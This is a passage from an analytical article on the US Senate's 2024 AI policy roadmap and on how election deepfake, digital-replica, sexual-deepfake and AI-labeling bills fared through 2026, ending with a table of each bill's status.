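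The roadmap's wording is firmest on funding. The senators named agencies, programs and a bill, the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power and data. They wanted annual spending on non-defense AI to reach at least $32 billion as soon as possible. The article by Miller and her colleagues lists the programs but not this total.

The sum came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired. Schumer said after the first forum that one guest had asked for $32 billion, and according to the official summary of the second forum, every participant supported the commission's figures. This is the clearest case of an idea moving from the forums into the roadmap, though counting who had seats at the forums would not show it.

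The recommendations on new legislation vary in firmness. The senators urged committees to write a bill ensuring that the law on child sexual abuse material covers images made with AI, and they supported a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law." But they only asked committees to "consider" a ban on social scoring systems, which rate citizens on their behavior. In many other items, the senators only raised the question of whether a law is needed, so the article's heading for this group overstates how firm the recommendations are.

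On liability, the senators wrote that AI changes quickly and acts with varying degrees of autonomy, which makes it hard to assign legal responsibility. They encouraged committees to consider whether new or clearer standards are needed to hold developers, deployers or users accountable for harm. Participants in the sixth forum had argued at length about how Section 230 applies to AI, but the senators took no position on it, and the roadmap mentions only an unrelated Section 230 of a defense law, on careers in digital engineering.

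In the roadmap, the senators noted that experts do not agree on what "artificial general intelligence" means or when a system would qualify. They asked committees to define the term better, estimate how likely such a system is and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy based on the answers. Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) reported that the roadmap did not mention extinction risks. The senators did not use the word "extinction," but they referred to "potential doomsday scenarios" in their introduction and to existential risks in their summary of the eighth forum.

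The senators did not propose a license for AI models. The closest they came was asking committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before a model's release, a request the article omits. Altman had asked for such evaluations a year earlier.

### The critics and Schumer's reply

Critics mainly said the senators had been specific about money but vague about protecting people. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said the roadmap had few legislative proposals and a lot of "send to committee to consider," The Hill reported. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed to the senators' acknowledgment that "some have concerns" about AI's unequal effects on different groups. His organization had given evidence of such effects.

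The day after the roadmap came out, Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected 20 statements in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* and described civil society reactions as "almost uniformly negative," with some exceptions. Their collection was not a representative sample, and Frazier (2024) called it helpful but incomplete in *The Road to Regulating AI*.

Eight of the 20 statements came from people who had attended a forum. Omaar was pleased that the senators had put innovation first. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge had a mixed view but valued the forums for educating senators. The other six were mainly critical. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law compared the roadmap to a treadmill, with "lots of energy expended, but little forward movement."

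Industry was happier with the roadmap. Krishna commended it, and a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle welcomed its focus on innovation. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, also liked much of it but objected that some provisions addressed "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks." He was referring to possible export controls on powerful AI systems and a proposal to study when the government should classify a system the way it classifies nuclear secrets.

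Kak and West went further than most critics and called the forums a "stalling tactic." On May 20, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 52 other organizations and advocates published a "shadow report" responding to the roadmap (EPIC, 2024). Axios (2024) quoted the report's warning against any legislative process that begins "with industry in the driver's seat."

There is little evidence of deliberate stalling. Committees kept holding AI hearings during the forums, including three in the week of the first forum. But when the series ended in December, Rounds said it was now time for the committees "to actually step in," which suggests that some of the work had been on hold.

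Schumer answered the criticism at the press conference where he presented the roadmap. "We're not kicking the ball down the road," he said, adding that the committees had always been the next step. He expected a good number of them to produce bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of the year. In his floor speech, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he said more than 70 senators had attended at least one forum.

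His reply was consistent with what he had promised in June 2023, and some committees did act. About two months after the roadmap, Schumer reported in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts* that the Commerce and Homeland Security committees had held markups. But the Commerce Committee's seven bills were still stalled at the end of the year, waiting for floor time, which Schumer, as majority leader, controlled more than anyone else.

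## Bills on elections, deepfakes and AI labels, and how far they got

On November 29, 2023, after the seventh of his closed forums, Schumer told reporters that AI legislation was "months, not days, not years" away. He named elections as one of his highest priorities. Senators had already written bills on elections, deepfakes and labels for AI-made content. Miller covered these bills mainly in her 2023 forum tracker, so this section takes the later votes and outcomes from other sources.

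### A disclaimer or a ban

Miller describes two election bills by Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Senate Rules Committee, which oversees federal elections. In May 2023, Klobuchar and fellow Democrats Cory Booker and Michael Bennet introduced the REAL Political Ads Act, which would require a disclaimer on every political ad that uses AI-generated images or video. In September, she joined Hawley, Coons and the Maine Republican Susan Collins on the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban "materially deceptive" AI content that falsely depicts federal candidates.

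Miller calls the second bill a total ban, but Klobuchar told the Senate that it would not apply to parody, satire or reporting by news organizations, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024). She added that candidates could sue over fakes of themselves.

If a campaign ran a video in which an AI copy of its opponent promised to close a local army base, a disclaimer law alone would allow the video as long as it carried a notice, but the ban would make it illegal. If the campaign instead used AI to draw a burning city behind the opponent's real words, the video would need a disclaimer but would probably not break the ban, because the candidate's words and image are genuine.

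The fifth forum, in November 2023, dealt with elections. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee told Miller about two right-wing activists who had made 85,000 robocalls in 2020, largely to Black Americans. The calls falsely warned that police would use mail voters' data to execute old warrants and that creditors would use it to collect debts. Hewitt called the technology "primitive" and cheap. He said that with AI, the two men could have targeted Black voters more precisely and cloned the voice of someone those voters trusted, such as Hewitt himself.

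Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw voter intimidation as the act of a person using a technology, and said existing laws still apply when that technology is AI. Hewitt's example partly supports Huddleston. The activists lost in court under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and threatening voters in a cloned voice should be just as illegal. But the court case could not undo the calls, and cheap voice cloning makes it easier for others to make similar ones. Hewitt wanted developers to test AI tools before and after release, which neither of Klobuchar's bills would require.

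Huddleston also doubted that Congress could define which ads need a label. She worried that something as innocuous as automatic captions on a campaign video could trigger the requirement.

Yael Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League complained instead that labels do too little. She pointed to reporting that Adobe had sold AI-made images of the Israel-Gaza conflict. Adobe had labeled the images as synthetic when it licensed them, but Eisenstat said this did not prevent all the harm once people spread them online. Anyone who reposts such an image can leave out the label. Amy Cohen, who heads the National Association of State Election Directors, wanted labels that people can read without special tools or knowledge, though a voter who wants to believe a fake may still ignore them.

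On the day of the forum, Meta said it would require advertisers to disclose AI in political ads. Microsoft, which also endorsed the ban, had announced its own election measures the day before. Miller noted that critics often see voluntary commitments as a way to avoid regulation, and Klobuchar said the country needed laws as well.

### Approved in committee, blocked on the floor

The Rules Committee held its markup on May 15, 2024, the day the roadmap came out. The disclaimer bill it considered was the AI Transparency in Elections Act, not the older REAL Political Ads Act. Senator Amy Klobuchar had introduced the newer bill that March with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. According to her office's *Klobuchar statement on bipartisan Senate AI working group roadmap*, it covered ads "substantially generated" by AI and exempted minor changes such as cropping and color editing. That wording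 largely addresses Huddleston's concern about captions.

A third bill, the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act, would have the federal Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines for election offices. The guidelines would cover the use of AI in running elections, cybersecurity and the spread of false information, according to *Senate Rules Committee considers elections and AI legislation* (Silvan, Mellerio and Dowdall, 2024). The commission would also have to report on how AI was used in the 2024 elections. The law firm Mintz (2024) gave the deadline for that report as November 5, 2025.

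The committee approved the guidelines bill 11–0, but the ban and the disclaimer bill each passed 9–2 on party lines, as Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills* reported. Those counts leave out senators who voted by proxy, including Mitch McConnell and Ted Cruz, who opposed the ban and the disclaimer bill, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security* (2024).

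Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, said the two contested bills would restrict speech beyond deepfakes. She also thought states should regulate their own elections, and argued that campaigns might get a fraudulent ad removed faster under existing state law than through a federal process.

On July 31, with fewer than 100 days left before the election, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass both contested bills by unanimous consent. Fischer blocked both by objecting. Minutes earlier, Schumer had spoken in favor of the bills. He could have scheduled recorded votes, but opponents could then have forced him to find 60 votes to end debate.

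Fischer argued that the ban would cover ads made with common editing programs and that its vague terms would "inevitably chill" protected speech. Although a routine edit should not count as materially deceptive, a campaign cannot be sure how a court will read that phrase and might drop a lawful ad to avoid a lawsuit.

Klobuchar's example shows how hard it is to draw this line. Elon Musk had just posted a long video in which a copy of Kamala Harris's voice said things she had not said. Klobuchar considered it a parody, which the ban would allow, but feared that people who heard only a few sentences would think it was real. She wanted the second bill so that videos like this would carry a disclaimer.

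According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024), Fischer objected that the disclaimer bill echoed the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act, two failed bills on who pays for political advertising, and would put a similar burden on speech. Klobuchar replied that the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. She also said 18 states had passed laws on AI in elections, and that eight of them, including Republican-led Florida, required disclaimers.

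The state laws are good evidence that disclaimers can win support from both parties. But they aren't evidence against Fischer's argument that states should handle the matter. Klobuchar's better answer to Fischer was that her bills concerned federal candidates, and that voters in about half the states would probably still have no such protection.

Klobuchar hoped to reach a deal with Fischer in the fall, at least on disclaimers. The Congress ended without a deal, and the guidelines bill died too, despite its unanimous committee vote. Axios (2025) reported that Klobuchar, Hawley, Coons and Collins reintroduced the ban in April 2025.

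### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act deals with digital replicas, AI-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance. Senators Coons and Klobuchar and their Republican colleagues Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis published a draft in October 2023. It would hold people and companies liable for producing a replica without the person's consent. A platform would also be liable for hosting a replica it knew was made without consent.

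Miller reported on the draft in her account of the seventh forum. Senator Young had predicted that labor would be the most divisive subject, and Miller judged he was right, mainly because of disputes over intellectual property.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, wanted a federal property right in a person's voice and likeness and endorsed the draft's protections. The union had just negotiated a contract with the film studios that gave its members substantial control over their replicas. A federal right would also apply to anyone who hadn't signed that contract, such as a stranger who clones an actor's voice.

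Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, was not ready to support the draft. He agreed that Congress could reasonably consider protecting actors and recording artists from being replaced without permission, but told Miller that the bill needed stronger First Amendment protections. For example, a studio might want to recreate a dead president for a historical drama without the president's heirs being able to stop the film. The association also opposed requiring "MADE WITH AI" labels in movie scenes because it thought they could be unconstitutional compelled speech.

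Both men testified at a Senate hearing on the draft on April 30, 2024. In Prithvi Iyer's *Transcript* (2024), also for Tech Policy Press, Coons points out that many state laws protect mainly celebrities who earn money from their likeness, while this bill would protect everyone. He listed the main points still in dispute:

- whether platforms should take down replicas after receiving a notice
- which uses the First Amendment should exempt
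- whether the right should last 70 years after death
- whether the federal law should override similar state laws
- how people with little money and small losses could enforce their rights

Tillis hoped to pass the bill that year but said the senators could at least set a baseline for the next Congress. The bill more or less became that baseline. Its sponsors introduced it in 2024, again in 2025, and in revised form on May 20, 2026, according to the law firm Manatt's history of the bill, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026).

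The 2026 version would let people who post a replica contest a complaint about it, and would exempt libraries, archives and research institutions. It would also override future state laws on replicas. By then the studios had come to support the bill. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists the Motion Picture Association, SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, YouTube and Disney among its endorsers.

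The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on June 18, 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It went on the Senate calendar six days later. According to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026), a license to use someone's likeness could last no more than ten years during that person's life, and would have to be in writing and describe the intended uses.

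The bill did not get through the Senate despite the agreement between actors and studios. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported, citing Politico, that Blackburn tried to pass it on September 30 and Cruz alone blocked it. The two Republicans had long disagreed about how to regulate AI.

### Two bills on sexual deepfakes

Senators have found it easier to agree on sexual deepfakes. Miller has no known article on either of the two main bills, the DEFIANCE Act and the Take It Down Act.

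The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue those who knowingly make or share sexually explicit deepfakes of them without consent. They could also sue anyone who requests and receives such images, or who keeps them to share. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A label saying the image is fake would be no defense, since viewers can know an image is fake and still use it to humiliate someone.

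The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in July 2024, a few months after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread online. Schumer called it an example of the AI guardrails he wanted, according to techyes' *Senate passes defiance act non consensual intimate ai deepfakes*. The House did not pass it before that Congress ended. The Senate passed a new version by unanimous consent on January 13, 2026, but it stalled in the House again.

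Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who leads the House effort with Florida Republican Laurel Lee, said in January that her talks with Speaker Mike Johnson had been "positive and encouraging," according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026). By July she thought the bill was stuck because her name was on it, according to *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (DeFrank, 2026). In November Paris Hilton went back to the Capitol to press for a vote, and CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) described the bill as still stalled.

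The Take It Down Act, by Cruz and Klobuchar, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires social media companies to set up a process for removing reported images. Like the election bills, it at first failed to get unanimous consent. Booker objected to Cruz's request, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'*. The Senate passed it later in 2024 and again in 2025, according to techyes' *Take it down act passes senate ai deepfakes*. The House also passed it in 2025, and President Trump signed it that May.

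Cruz and Klobuchar worked together on this bill but disagreed on election deepfakes, probably largely because of the subject. Few senators want to defend fake sexual images of real people, but a rule on campaign ads restricts political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly, and would also apply to senators' own campaigns.

### Labels and interpretable models

The AI Labeling Act, by Brian Schatz and John Kennedy, would apply well beyond election ads. It would require clear labels on AI-generated content and disclosures to people using a chatbot. Miller quotes Schatz's argument that the burden belongs "on companies, not consumers," who should not have to search code to tell whether AI made something.

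Miller wrote that the two senators introduced the bill on October 24, 2023, the day of the second forum, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill targets labels and disclosures on AI products* (2023) also gave the October date. But the official text on Congress.gov, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2691* (2023), is dated July 27. The October date probably comes from Schatz promoting the bill that day, as Senator Brian Schatz's office's *Schatz Explains the Importance of the AI Labeling Act* (2023) shows. LegiScan's *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (2023) lists only one action, the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee.

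People can learn from a label that they are dealing with AI, but not how the system reached its answer. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, addressed the lack of explanation at the seventh forum. She works on interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow. She wants the law to forbid "black box" models, whose workings people cannot follow, in high-stakes decisions such as those in health care and criminal justice if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

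Suppose a court uses a model to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and a clerk enters three past convictions instead of one. If the model is a short table that adds points for age and convictions, the defendant's lawyer can see the mistake and work out the correct score. A black box might produce the same wrong score without showing that the convictions affected it.

Rudin's rule would not sacrifice accuracy, because it allows a black box wherever one performs better. But it is hard to prove that no equally good interpretable model exists, and a company selling a black box has little reason to look for one. Regulators could require companies to search for one and publish the comparison. Miller mentions no bill that would impose the rule.

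Labels on a model's output would not reveal what the model was trained on. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, told Miller that AI companies had copied nearly everything on news websites to train their models, but that nobody outside the companies could know the full extent because they don't disclose their training material.

### The outcomes

Two other bills from the period would have supported research and studies instead of setting rules for AI content. The four forum hosts introduced the first, S. 3050, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, in October 2023. It called for a program to reward people who find flaws in AI systems, and for reports on data sharing, financial regulation and military uses of AI. The second was the CREATE AI Act, the research bill that the hosts later backed in their roadmap.

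| Bill | Furthest stage in the 118th Congress | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| REAL Political Ads Act | Introduced, May 2023 | Died in January 2025 |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Approved by committee, May 2024; blocked on the floor in July | Reintroduced, April 2025 |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Approved by committee, May 2024; blocked on the floor in July | Died in January 2025 |
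| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | Approved by committee, May 2024 | Died in January 2025 |
| NO FAKES Act | Introduced, 2024 | Approved by committee, June 2026; blocked on the floor in September |
| DEFIANCE Act | Passed the Senate, July 2024 | Passed the Senate again, January 2026; no House vote by early December |
| Take It Down Act | Passed the Senate, 2024 | Law since May 2025 |
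| AI Labeling Act (S. 2691) | Introduced, July 2023 | Died in January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act (S. 3050) | Introduced, October 2023 | Died in January 2025 |
| CREATE AI Act | Approved by committee, July 2024 | Reintroduced in the House, 2025 |

When Schumer said "months," the 118th Congress had 13 months left. In that time the Senate passed two of these ten bills, both on sexual images, and the House passed neither. The Take It Down Act became law almost 18 months after his remark, when Republicans controlled the Senate and Schumer no longer set its schedule. He had also called elections a priority, but the Senate held no floor vote on any of the four election bills before the November 2024 election.
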